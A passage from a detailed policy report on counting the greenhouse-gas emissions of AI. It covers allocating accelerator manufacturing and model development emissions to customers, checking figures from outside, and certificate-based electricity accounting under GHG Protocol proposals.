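B's figure doubles between the first row and the last, although B does nothing differently, because the last rule assigns it emissions from machines that A has reserved and left idle. A rule for dedicated capacity should therefore assign a machine's emissions to whoever reserved it, even if it is idle.

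The footprint of unrented accelerators is harder to assign. The white paper would include idle and reserved capacity in the footprint of the service, since providers keep spare machines to answer customers quickly at busy times. That argument is good for a modest reserve but much weaker for a provider that bought too many chips, because its customers would then report the emissions from the surplus.

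Providers also need a rule for machines that leave service early. If the provider scrapped the accelerators after three years of a planned five, 12,000 tonnes of manufacturing emissions would not yet be assigned to any customer. It could assign them to the last year's customers, or keep them in its own account and disclose that it had done so. If it ran the machines for seven years, it would assign no manufacturing emissions to customers in the last two.

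### What the working group is considering

Slides from GHG Protocol (2025) list suppliers' equipment, such as a cloud provider's servers, as a topic for the Scope 3 working group's October meeting. The group is to discuss whether reporting the emissions from making this equipment should be required or optional.

Data quality is one concern. In minutes from August 2025, GHG Protocol (2025) records that one member doubted a similar proposal for fuels because few emission factors include the manufacture of the equipment that produces the fuel, which would make any calculation unreliable and difficult. Another member thought the idea had clear merit and might be feasible if the standard told companies where to find reliable data. The second member also noted that the equipment's lifetime affects how much its manufacture matters, since spreading the emissions over five years gives an annual figure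 20 times as high as spreading them over 100.

The short life of accelerators is a reason to treat them differently from most equipment. A cloud provider's servers wear out or become obsolete within several years, while a refinery or a railway may last for decades. If reporting the emissions from making suppliers' equipment is optional in every industry, the rule will omit more of the annual footprint in computing than in industries with long-lived plant.

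### Whether the data are good enough for a mandate

Independent estimates for the same accelerator differ, but less than one might expect. For the A100 with 40 GB, Morand and colleagues calculate 123 kg, and a study for the French agency ADEME found 126 kg. Across six cards, the two sets of estimates differ by up to a third. The H100 shows a larger gap:

| Part of one H100 | Morand and colleagues | Nvidia |
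|---|---|---|
| Memory | 176 kg | 68 kg |
| Processor | 16 kg | 42 kg |
| Everything else | 33 kg | 53 kg |
| Total | 225 kg | 164 kg |

The totals are closer than the parts because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Morand and colleagues base their processor factor on Intel chips made at a factory in Ireland in 2016 and 2017 with an older process, which probably makes the processor figure too low. They also assume that memory holds no more data per square centimetre than the average for 2015 to 2021, which probably makes the memory figure too high.

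The two studies may describe different cards. Nvidia's board has 80 GB of memory per accelerator, but the 176 kg figure corresponds to 96 GB under Morand and colleagues' factors. With 80 GB, their total would be about 197 kg, only a fifth above Nvidia's.

Studies disagree about which component contributes most. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, attribute 81% of the A100's manufacturing emissions to the GPU chip, whereas Morand and colleagues' model attributes about 13% to the processor and 60% to memory. The studies may divide the package differently, since memory and processor sit side by side in it. Either way, a regulator couldn't yet use such breakdowns to decide which supplier to press for cuts. Falk and colleagues also found that collecting data from an actual card changed their carbon estimate only modestly but raised their estimate of metal and mineral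 depletion by 33%.

The disagreement over the H100 is small relative to a developer's total emissions. A difference of 61 kg per card comes to 6,100 tonnes for 100,000 cards, while running the example's accelerators emits 368,000 tonnes every year. On Sweden's grid, the same electricity would emit about 21,000 tonnes a year, so the difference would no longer be trivial.

The choice of boundary affects the figure far more than any dispute over emission factors. An H100 accounts for 164 kg if the footprint ends at Nvidia's board and about 1.5 tonnes, roughly nine times as much, if it includes Jean Zay's servers, storage, power and cooling. A regulator can remove this difference by specifying what the figure must cover.

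Chip makers already know a good deal about the footprint of their products. Nvidia collected supplier data for parts that make up more than 90% of the B200 board's weight when it calculated the board's footprint. Weight is a poor measure of coverage, though, because making a heavy heat sink can cause far lower emissions than making a few grams of silicon. Nvidia's list of parts with supplier data also does not mention memory, the largest source of emissions. In its 2026 financial year, Nvidia began to use supplier data for key components in its company-wide Category 1 figure, which it had previously calculated entirely from spending.

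Nvidia's Scope 3 emissions rose from 3.6 million tonnes in its 2024 financial year to 10.7 million in 2026, mainly because of purchased components and manufacturing, according to Greenpeace. If Nvidia did not recalculate the earlier years with its new method, part of the increase may come from the change in method.

Outsiders lack the details they need to make their own estimates. Morand and colleagues left out the B200 and B300 because they could not find the chips' area, and *DumpsterCluster* bases its estimate of the B200's emissions on the closest manufacturing process for which data are public. Google withholds the chip size of three of its five TPUs. Nvidia does not appear to have published a footprint for its rack-sized GB200 and GB300 systems or for the newer Vera Rubin platform.

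Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding details such as chip sizes than for withholding the emissions total. Schneider and colleagues used secret chip sizes in their calculation but still published the emissions, noting that the totals do not inherently reveal a chip's design. Nvidia's summaries disclose more, breaking the total down by type of component.

GHG Protocol's plan to break Scope 3 figures down by type of data would also help, because readers could distinguish supplier-specific data from spending-based estimates. In a January 2026 survey, 28 of 48 members wanted to require subcategories within at least some Scope 3 categories. If Category 2 were among them, readers might be able to separate the emissions from making accelerators from those of constructing office buildings. Some members also asked for product footprints to count as specific data for as long as they remain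 valid, typically three to five years, which would let a buyer use Nvidia's B200 figure without requesting a new one every year.

The evidence supports a mandate that starts with the sellers of a few important parts. Memory, processors and other chips account for 77% of the B200 board's footprint, and few companies make them. Each could report a cradle-to-gate total for every product it sells, using a boundary set by law. Cloud providers could add industry averages for server casings, racks and buildings, label them as averages, and assign each tenant its share of the total.

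## How to count development when models are retrained often

Some developers release a new model every few months and are already working on the next one when customers start using the latest. This doesn't complicate a yearly company inventory, which counts all the computing in the year, whichever model it was for. To calculate a figure for one model, however, a developer has to decide which computing belongs to that model, and a figure for one request also depends on how many requests should share the emissions.

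Reporting by company doesn't remove those decisions entirely. A bank that buys AI services has to include their cradle-to-gate emissions in its own Scope 3 report, and these arguably include a share of the emissions from developing the model.

### How much happens outside the final training run

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' weights and training records, has released unusually detailed figures. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers a series of small models with up to 13 billion active parameters. The team logged the power draw of the GPUs in one server more than once a second throughout each run, then scaled the result up to all the servers involved. They did this for the final runs and for 813 earlier runs that tested settings, designs and data mixtures.

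*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) repeats the exercise for Olmo 3, a newer family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 t | 647 t |
| Experiments and failed runs | 159 t | 2,757 t |
| Generating training data | Not counted | 675 t |
| Making the hardware | 22 t | 172 t |
| Total | 493 t | 4,251 t |
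| Final runs' share of the total | 63% | 15% |
| Water | 2.8 million litres | 15.9 million litres |

Part of the increase in the total comes from a change of method. The 2025 study counted only the GPUs' electricity and the data centre's overheads, while the 2026 study multiplied the GPU figure by 1.74 to include the rest of the server. Without that factor, emissions from electricity would have risen about fivefold instead of nearly ninefold.

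The change of method doesn't explain why the final runs' share fell so far. Olmo 3 went through more stages of training, and each one needed its own experiments. Experiments took 68.5% of the computing in pretraining, the first and largest stage, and more than 91% in the later stages that tuned the models' behaviour. The 2026 paper puts experiments at about half of all computing in the earlier study, but in the 2025 figures their emissions were half those of the final runs, or about a third of the total. The shift towards experiments was therefore larger than the 2026 paper suggests.

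The final run's share was smaller still for Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai built in nine months. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used Kyutai's internal logs to estimate the project's emissions at 319 tonnes. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the computing. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went on safety analyses and tests of what each design choice contributed, mostly after the final model was finished.

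Moshi was unusual because few people had built that kind of speech model before. For the ordinary language model inside it, the final run's share was about 15%, the same as for Olmo 3. López-Rauhut and colleagues also point out that Kyutai was a new laboratory that started from nothing. An established laboratory reuses what it learned on earlier projects, so some of the experiments behind its latest model are in an earlier project's records. Even with better meters, someone would still have to decide how far back a model's development goes.

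### Whether the same is true of the largest developers

The largest developers don't publish comparable emissions data, but some information about their spending is available. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research and development computing spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, in slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate for one video model.

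Spending is an imperfect guide to emissions. An idle GPU costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power, and GPUs are idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The final runs' share of emissions is therefore probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, but the difference may be small. For Olmo 3, experiments accounted for 82.2% of GPU time and 80.9% of GPU energy, excluding data generation.

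Newer evidence from Anthropic covers development as a whole. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing costs for the first half of 2026 were $8.9 billion, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If emissions roughly follow spending, a law that covered only inference would miss most of Anthropic's computing emissions, and one that added only the final training runs might still miss more than half.

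### Dividing development among requests

To give customers a figure per request, a developer has to amortise its development emissions, which means spreading them over the model's use. Companies can do the same with the emissions from making a server, but a server's working life is easier to predict. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper by Amazon researchers, start from a simple formula:

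emissions per request = development emissions counted ÷ requests over the model's lifetime

Three choices change the result. The first is where to draw the boundary. The 24.7 tonnes given earlier for training BLOOM cover only the electricity its GPUs used while working on the final run. Adding idle machines and shared infrastructure raises this to 39.3 tonnes, and adding hardware manufacturing raises it to 50.5. The whole project, including experiments and failed runs, comes to 123.8 tonnes, about five times the lowest figure.

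The developer also has to forecast the model's lifetime. Among the older models that Bashir and colleagues list, GPT-4 stayed in service for about 25 months and Claude 2 for about 13. Together, a twofold difference in lifetime and a fivefold difference in boundary can make figures for identical training runs differ tenfold.

The third choice is the functional unit, which SCI for AI also leaves open. Dividing development emissions by requests gives a one-word classification the same share as a long conversation, although energy per request can vary 6- to 25-fold within one model. Dividing by tokens or computing time would give the conversation a larger share. Bashir and colleagues multiply all three factors and conclude that two defensible reports could differ by more than a hundredfold. But changing the unit mainly shifts emissions between short and long requests without changing the average,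 so tenfold is a safer estimate for a typical request.

A hypothetical example shows how the boundary and the forecast interact. Developing a model emitted 100,000 tonnes, including 40,000 from the final training run. The developer expects the model to answer 3 trillion requests, but a better model replaces it after 1 trillion.

| Emissions counted | Over 3 trillion forecast requests | Over 1 trillion actual requests |
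|---|---|---|
| Final run only (40,000 t) | 0.013 g | 0.04 g |
| All development (100,000 t) | 0.033 g | 0.1 g |

The highest figure is 7.5 times the lowest, although the computing was the same. If the developer publishes 0.013 grams and never corrects it, its customers' shares will add up to about 13,000 tonnes by the time the model is retired. The other 87,000 tonnes won't appear in any per-request figure.

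### Correcting the forecast

Bashir and colleagues propose that developers start with a cautious forecast and revise it every quarter or year. When they retire a model, they would divide any remaining development emissions among the requests it actually served and correct the figures they published earlier.

In the example, the developer might notice after half a trillion requests that the model will reach only 1 trillion. If it counts just the final run, it will have assigned about 6,700 tonnes so far. It would then have to spread the remaining 33,300 tonnes over the next half trillion requests, at 0.067 grams each, so later customers would be assigned five times as much per request as earlier ones. The final correction would set everyone's figure at 0.04 grams per request, but many customers would already have filed their reports for the year.

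Request counts are commercially sensitive, so Scope3, a company that publishes methods for estimating digital emissions, suggests that a developer could instead publish the percentage of training emissions it has yet to assign. Forecasts of use can quickly become wrong. In Scope3's worked example, traffic to ChatGPT had been roughly flat for a year, then rose by 55% in June 2024 after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

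Bashir and colleagues propose three tiers for the boundary. Developers would report the final run now, along with estimates of what they had left out. They would add experiments and data processing once they had collected the records. The last tier covers questions that need agreement across the industry, such as how to share a base model's emissions among the companies that adapt it. The researchers want these agreements to become a product category rule, a document that fixes the boundary for everyone who reports on the same type of product.

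The first tier is a weak starting point for a law because its main figure would omit 96% of Moshi's computing, and the accompanying estimate could be rough. Bashir and colleagues note that life-cycle standards typically allow exclusions of about 1% of energy or mass, and that research and development far exceeds that. Their second tier relies on the ratio of a project's total GPU time to the GPU time of its final run, which they put at two to three for familiar designs. The ratio for Olmo 3 was 5.6, even excluding data generation, so regulators shouldn't adopt a standard multiplier from older models.

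Amortisation also makes development look like a one-off source of emissions that heavy use will eventually make negligible. For a frontier model whose training used 45,000 MWh, Bashir and colleagues calculate that, with the narrow boundary, training causes 94% of emissions per request at 10 million requests a day but only 6% at 2.5 billion. With the wide boundary, the second figure is 25%. A company that retrains constantly never finishes development, which helps explain how Anthropic could have many customers and still spend most of its computing budget on research.

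### Shared base models and updates

Developers often train one base model and turn it into several products. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, has an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. Final training of the shared base emitted 503 tonnes. Tuning emitted a further 33 tonnes for the reasoning version and 2 for the other. These are three ways to divide the 537 tonnes:

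| Rule | Reasoning version | Instruction version | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version counts the whole base | 536 t | 505 t | about 1,040 t |
| Split the base equally | 284 t | 253 t | 537 t |
| Split the base by energy used in tuning | 508 t | 29 t | 537 t |

The instruction version's footprint ranges from 29 to 505 tonnes, depending on the rule. Counting the whole base each time shows what it took to make that version, but the results can't be added together. The other two rules give the right total, but a developer could lower every product's figure by releasing more products from the same base. Publishing the base's 503 tonnes separately and listing only the emissions from tuning under each version would avoid both problems.

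Updating a model already in use raises a similar question. Suppose the invented model has answered 600 billion requests, with 0.1 grams assigned to each, leaving 40,000 of its 100,000 tonnes unassigned. The developer then trains it further, emitting another 10,000 tonnes, and expects the updated version to answer 800 billion requests.

If the update counts as a new model, its development emissions are 10,000 tonnes, or 0.0125 grams per request. If it counts as a continuation, the 40,000 tonnes carry over and the figure is 0.0625 grams, five times as high. Bashir and colleagues say no standard specifies which is correct. A developer free to choose would have good reason to give each update a new name, because the 40,000 tonnes would then be left out of the figures customers see, unless the developer raised the old model's figure.

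### Training on models' own output

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate training from inference. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering customers, and often takes far more energy than adjusting the weights.

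Generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the tuning specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, which is the main reason tuning the reasoning version used 17 times as much energy as tuning the instruction version. The Allen Institute also generated training data in advance on other computers, which emitted 675 tonnes, more than all of Olmo 3's final runs.

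If a law defined development as the computing that changes a model's weights, developers could classify most of this work as inference. Defining it by purpose would be better. Answering a customer's request would be inference, and generating text to build or test a model would be development. Development would also include running automated systems that use language models to design training experiments, which Morrison and colleagues expect to increase the emissions from experimentation. If a developer later trained on answers it had given to customers, generating those answers would still count as inference, because the emissions would have occurred anyway.

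In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another. If both models belong to the same company, its yearly total includes the emissions from both, but a developer that distills another company's model may benefit from emissions that it never reports. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models.

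If Claude's development emissions were the hypothetical 0.1 grams per request, those exchanges would account for 1.3 tonnes. A small share is reasonable in one sense, because Anthropic would have developed Claude with or without MiniMax. But a reader comparing the two companies' models might conclude that MiniMax had found a much cleaner way to reach similar abilities. A developer reporting emissions for a distilled model should therefore name the model that supplied the data and state that the figure excludes that model's development. A company that collected the output without permission would be reluctant to disclose this.

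### Descendants of open weights

People who download open weights can fine-tune them, merge them with other models or compress them to run on smaller machines. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the emissions of all these derivatives together. Raza and colleagues checked ten releases on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Developers disclosed carbon emissions for four of the five original models. They disclosed no energy, emissions or water figures for any of the five derivatives, although they named the model each one came from.

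Under the proposal, whoever publishes a derivative model would record the hardware, the hours it ran, the region or its grid's carbon intensity, the estimated water use and the parent model. Software could fill in much of this. Hugging Face or a similar site would then add up the figures for each family of models. Reporting would be voluntary, and rough estimates would be acceptable if labelled as such. In one example, a four-hour fine-tuning run on a single GPU uses 1.76 kWh and emits about 0.7 kg.

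Raza and colleagues argue that such small runs can add up to more than the original training. They estimate that derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 used 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the base model. Their own inputs don't support that estimate. They count 146 documented derivatives and assume at most 500 GPU-hours for each, which gives no more than 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the base model's. Reaching the low end of their estimate would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be enough undocumented derivatives to make up the difference, but nobody has shown that there are.

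Another estimate also suggests that large original models matter most. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Meta's disclosures for Llama 2, Llama 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model add up to almost 11,800 tonnes, about a fifth of that central estimate. Wang and colleagues also note that many of the site's roughly two million entries are copies or conversions that involved no new training.

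The parent model's emissions are a bigger accounting problem than the derivatives' own. Meta reported 2,290 tonnes for Llama 3. If all 146 derivatives each included that amount, they would report about 334,000 tonnes in total. Bashir and colleagues describe three alternatives. The original developer could report all the training emissions itself, publish an amount for users to add for each download, or let each user declare a share and explain how it chose it.

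Leaving a parent model's emissions with its original developer is simpler than dividing them by download. Dividing them would work badly, because a student may use a download for an afternoon and a bank may use one for years. Developers of derivative models would report only the emissions from the computing they added and link to the parent's figure. Adding up the figures for a whole family of models would give the right total, and a hobbyist would have very little to report.

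### Restating earlier years

The GHG Protocol's rules for revising old figures don't solve these problems. A company that tracks its progress chooses a base year and must recalculate that year's emissions after significant changes such as a merger, the sale of a business, a new calculation method or the discovery of a large error. It does not recalculate them just because the business has grown.

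Retraining more often is a form of growth. If a developer's development emissions rise from 100,000 tonnes in 2027 to 200,000 in 2029 because it trains twice as many models, it should leave the 2027 figure unchanged so that the increase is visible. If part of the increase comes from counting data generation as development for the first time, the developer should add emissions from data generation to the 2027 figure too. The rules would then prevent a change of definition from looking like a change in emissions, provided the developer reported development separately.

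The Scope 3 rules are less useful for reporting emissions per request. Recalculating a base year changes a company's own point of comparison, but a wrong forecast of a model's lifetime affects figures that thousands of customers may already have used. A law would need its own rule on when developers must send out corrections, for example when the figure changes by more than a fifth.

### A yearly total or a legal allocation rule

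Lawmakers could avoid most of these disputes by requiring each developer to report its development emissions once a year as a single company-wide figure. Nobody would have to forecast a model's lifetime or decide which product a base model's emissions should be assigned to. The developer would still have to separate development from inference, which requires good records when the same servers are used for both.

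The main drawback is that the line doesn't show emissions from individual models. A company that develops one enormous model and another that develops 20 small ones could report the same total. In the United States, requiring companies to include computing on rented machines could also raise the constitutional objection that stopped California's Scope 3 requirement.

The alternative is to set the boundary, the unit and the lifetime by law. A regulator might assign to each model the emissions from all the developer's computing since its previous release, and divide them by the number of tokens the model produces in its first 18 months. Developers would then all use the same rule, but they could plan around it. A company that had emitted 60,000 tonnes on experiments could release a minor model first, so that those emissions were assigned to it. The company's flagship, released a few weeks later,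 would be assigned only the 40,000 tonnes from its final training run.

Even under a rule that nobody exploited, development emissions per request would partly reflect a model's popularity. If two models each took 100,000 tonnes to develop, and one answered 2 trillion requests while the other answered 200 billion, their figures would be 0.05 and 0.5 grams per request. The popular model's figure would keep falling as its use grew, although its total emissions would be rising. Switching models also wouldn't prevent any past development emissions. The energy each model uses to answer is a better guide for customers choosing between them.

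The yearly line is the better basis for a law, and developers can also use it to calculate the figure that customers need for their own inventories. A developer could divide the year's development emissions by the year's requests or tokens. If development emitted 100,000 tonnes and the developer served 2 trillion requests, a bank that made 10 million of them would add 500 kg to its Category 1 figure. Customers' shares would add up to the developer's total every year, without a forecast that might need correcting. This year's customers would be assigned some of the emissions from next year's model, but financial accounts treat most research spending similarly. A developer that only publishes open weights has no request count to divide by, so all its development emissions would stay on its own line.

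Developers could still report each model's development emissions in its documentation without dividing them among requests. Morrison and colleagues suggest reporting the final run together with a multiplier for the rest of the project. For Olmo 3, the whole project emitted about 6.6 times as much as the final runs. Developers could disagree about which experiments belong in the multiplier, but the yearly company total would include them all.

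## Whether anyone outside the company can check the figures

A developer that reports a yearly total for its development emissions holds most of the records behind it, such as cloud bills, job logs and lists of abandoned runs. Anyone else who wants to test the total has to rebuild it from public information. The formula that Wang and colleagues used for open models shows what that takes:

emissions = (training computation ÷ chip speed) × power per chip × time factor × grid emissions per kWh

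Chip speed is the number of operations a chip sustains per second. The power per chip includes cooling and other overheads, and the time factor allows for restarts and debugging. The number of chips cancels out, because twice as many chips would finish in half the time.

Consider an invented model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draw 1.2 kilowatts each. Training took about 34.7 million chip-hours and 41,700 MWh. With a time factor of 1 and a grid that emits 0.35 tonnes per MWh, it emitted about 14,600 tonnes. An outsider who has to guess one or more of these inputs gets a range instead:

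| What the outsider has to guess | Range of guesses | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, from the model's size and training data | Half to double the true figure | 7,300–29,200 t |
| Chip speed, from the hardware and its utilisation | 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 per second | 11,700–19,400 t |
| Location | Sweden's grid to Poland's | 830–29,200 t |
| All three | All of the above | 330–77,800 t |

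Location matters most in this example, so disclosing the grid would narrow the range more than disclosing the model's size would. For a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, outsiders often have to guess all three.

### The decline in disclosure

Developers used to publish more of this information. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) covers 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025. It records whether developers reported energy use or emissions directly, or at least published the training computation or the weights, which would let outsiders make an estimate.

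No developer reported energy or emissions directly before 2019, and only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018 came with enough data for an estimate. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. It then fell sharply as companies released more commercial models, and by early 2025 most new notable models came with no usable information. The 10% includes estimates based on a chip's rated power, so it overstates how much developers measured.

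Luccioni and colleagues also found that 84% of the tokens processed in May 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many models, went through models with no disclosure. Only 2% went through a model with directly reported figures, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The sample leaves out people who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT.

The count of 754 models has not been updated in 2026, but customers still get little data. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) reports that no major provider publishes its inference energy per token. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers emissions reports, but as of October 2026 none broke down AI use by model.

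Weak estimates spread when better data is unavailable. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the claim that a query uses 3 Wh, or ten times as much as a Google search. The claim comes from a remark about the cost of AI queries by Alphabet's chairman, who had no connection to OpenAI. Someone later combined his remark with Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search.

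### Estimating the emissions of open models

*Hugging Carbon* shows that outsiders can check estimates more thoroughly when developers publish more. Wang and colleagues sorted models into three groups by how well they were documented. The best-documented models had enough data to cross-check an estimate in several ways. For partly documented models, the researchers filled the gaps using patterns from the first group, and for the rest they relied on rough assumptions.

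Their total could be off by 40% in either direction. The error for a single poorly documented model could be much larger, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in a total. Hugging Face has offered developers a field for reporting emissions since 2022, but fewer than 0.2% of the site's entries use it.

Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound, since it excludes closed models and less popular open ones. The method also starts from released models, so it can't count experiments that never led to a release. Outsiders know how much experiments added to Olmo 3's emissions only because the Allen Institute published its records.

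### What customers do instead

Companies that buy AI services sometimes have to report emissions before better data is available. From the 2027 financial year, the EU's revised reporting standards ask companies to show emissions from purchased cloud computing and data-centre services separately within Category 1, where applicable. According to Llopis-Garcia, most companies either leave AI out or multiply their spending by an average emissions factor for the whole computing sector.

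Llopis-Garcia, who works at SOMA AI in Barcelona, published an alternative in June 2026 and has since revised it. The calculation depends on what data the customer has:

| Tier | Customer's data | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The supplier's report on the emissions from the customer's own use | Use the supplier's figure |
| 2a | Exact token counts from the bill | Tokens × emission factor |
| 2b | Number of messages or users | Estimate the tokens, then multiply by the factor |
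| 1 | Spending | Spending, adjusted for inflation × sector average |

The emission factor adds emissions from four sources: the electricity used to serve the model, server manufacturing, data centre construction, and the final training runs spread over the tokens the model will serve. Emissions from the rest of development go on a separate line. For a mid-sized model on an average grid, the factor is 0.039 kg per million billed tokens. When a closed model's size is secret, Llopis-Garcia assigns it to a size class based on its developer's product tiers, so a customer's figure can depend on whether the model's name contains "mini" or "ultra".

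Spending-based figures were 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as these physical estimates for the same purchases. Llopis-Garcia has not tested his method against metered energy, so the comparison doesn't show that spending-based figures are wrong by that much. No major provider gives customers an independently checked report of their emissions by model or service, so Tier 3 is empty for now.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., August 2026) proposes a similar set of tiers. Its example company spends $100,000 a year on 17.6 billion tokens. The spending method gives 13.4 tonnes, and the token method gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes.

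Using Llopis-Garcia's factor for a mid-sized model, the same company would report about 0.7 tonnes. Treating the model as a frontier one would raise this to roughly 2.7 tonnes. The two methods assume different grids and training emissions, which explains part of the gap. Still, a customer could cut its reported emissions by more than 80% by changing methods, without changing how it uses AI.

The white paper asks providers to publish the data that would settle such differences:

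- the electricity each model uses per token
- the serving region and its grid emissions
- embodied and training emissions
- data-centre overheads

It suggests that customers first ask how much electricity the model uses per token and which region it is served from. With these, a customer could calculate the largest part of its inference emissions without knowing the model's size or the chips it runs on.

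### How errors pass down the chain

Customers' estimates rely on a few published figures. The white paper bases its default for electricity on Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt, which it assumes is about 500 tokens long. For training, it rounds Meta's figure for Llama 3.3 to 10,000 tonnes and divides that by an assumed 100 trillion tokens. A bank that used these defaults for Claude would be reporting emissions based on Google's and Meta's data, so its figure would not change if Anthropic halved its energy per token.

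A report from the developer would fix this, but the bank would then depend on the developer's accuracy. In the previous section's example, a bank's 10 million requests accounted for 500 kg of a developer's 100,000 tonnes of development emissions. If the developer had left out 40,000 tonnes of failed runs, the bank would report only 300 kg. The bank's auditor could confirm the number of requests and the arithmetic without discovering the omission.

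The developer may in turn depend on its cloud provider for data, and the EU's form allows "N/A" when a supplier withholds critical data. So the Ninth Circuit majority had some reason to doubt the accuracy of Scope 3 estimates, at least for AI services. But much of the inaccuracy comes from missing supplier data, which developers and cloud providers could be required to disclose.

Only the developer has the customer records needed to check whether all the customers' shares add up to its total. Llopis-Garcia acknowledges that figures calculated with his method may not add up to any provider's reported emissions.

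### Certificates and hourly matching

Even when a developer reports its electricity use correctly, it can publish two very different emissions figures. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for training Llama 3.3 by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method.

A renewable energy certificate shows that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of clean electricity. The 2015 rules let companies match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so solar certificates can cover power used at night, as Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy* explains. A certificate's climate benefit also depends on location, since a new solar farm displaces more fossil fuel in coal-heavy Wyoming than in California, where solar power is already abundant.

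GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) proposed that large companies match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The clean power would also have to come from the same grid area, or from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. For electricity covered by neither a matching certificate nor a share of the utility's standard clean supply, companies would use the emissions rate of the power that nobody has claimed, or a fossil-fuel rate if that is unavailable.

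The change would matter a great deal for a training cluster that runs day and night. The 100,000 rented accelerators draw 120 megawatts and use 1.05 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Suppose the developer buys certificates for the same amount of solar power, all generated during eight hours of each day. The solar farms produce 360 megawatts in those hours, but the cluster can use only 120. The other two-thirds of the certificates would no longer count. If unclaimed power emits 0.45 tonnes per MWh, the results are:

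| Method | Electricity covered by certificates | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Not applicable | 368,000 t |
| Market-based, yearly matching | 1.05 TWh | 0 t |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 0.35 TWh | 315,000 t |

To get back to zero, the developer would need batteries, or clean power that runs at night. Pausing training after dark would also work but leave expensive chips idle. The proposal lets companies without hourly meter data spread their yearly use evenly over all hours, which is reasonable for a cluster that trains constantly but less so for one whose use rises and falls with customer demand. It also includes a clause for existing contracts, so some developers might keep counting older solar deals under yearly matching.

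Heatmap reported in 2025 that Google was the idea's biggest corporate defender, while Meta and Amazon wanted a method that credits companies for the fossil-fuel emissions their purchases displace. That method could reward a solar farm in Wyoming more than one in California, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the purchase, which nobody can observe. Google is now expanding its use of certificates that track clean energy by the hour, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

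Only 22% of respondents to GHG Protocol's consultation, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and make reports harder to prepare and audit. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) says its standards board responded in July by asking for more work on several market-based approaches. Hourly matching may therefore become one option among several, or be dropped from the final standard.

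GHG Protocol (2026) is considering dividing each company's report into three statements: physical emissions, emissions based on contracts and certificates, and the estimated effects of the company's climate actions. This would make it harder for a developer that uses certificates to report zero emissions to present that figure as its physical emissions.

Another standard-setter, the Science Based Targets initiative, has left hourly matching optional for now in its rules for corporate climate targets. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation in each hour, according to Wright (2026), *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

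A developer that has bought clean-power certificates for half its electricity could assign them all to its flagship model and report zero emissions for that model. To prevent this, the white paper proposes that providers spread clean power across all their computing in proportion to use, and disclose how they did so.

Outsiders can check location-based figures more easily, because they need to know only how much electricity the company used in each region and the grid's emission factor. The GHG Protocol's proposal would help by requiring companies with detailed enough electricity data to use the most precise factor that is public, free and from a credible source. Companies could still choose to pay for a more precise factor, and outsiders might then be unable to repeat the calculation.

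### What a rival could learn

Developers have commercial reasons to keep some of these data secret. The white paper lists energy per model, the number of requests a server handles at once, hardware utilisation and lifetime token counts as sensitive. How much a disclosure reveals depends on how detailed it is.

A yearly company total reveals little to rivals. A rival that saw 1.05 TWh could divide it by the 8,760 hours in a year and 1.2 kilowatts per accelerator, and conclude that the developer ran about 100,000 accelerators. It wouldn't learn how many models the developer trained or how it trained them. Rivals can often find similar information in contracts already, such as Anthropic's lease for 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

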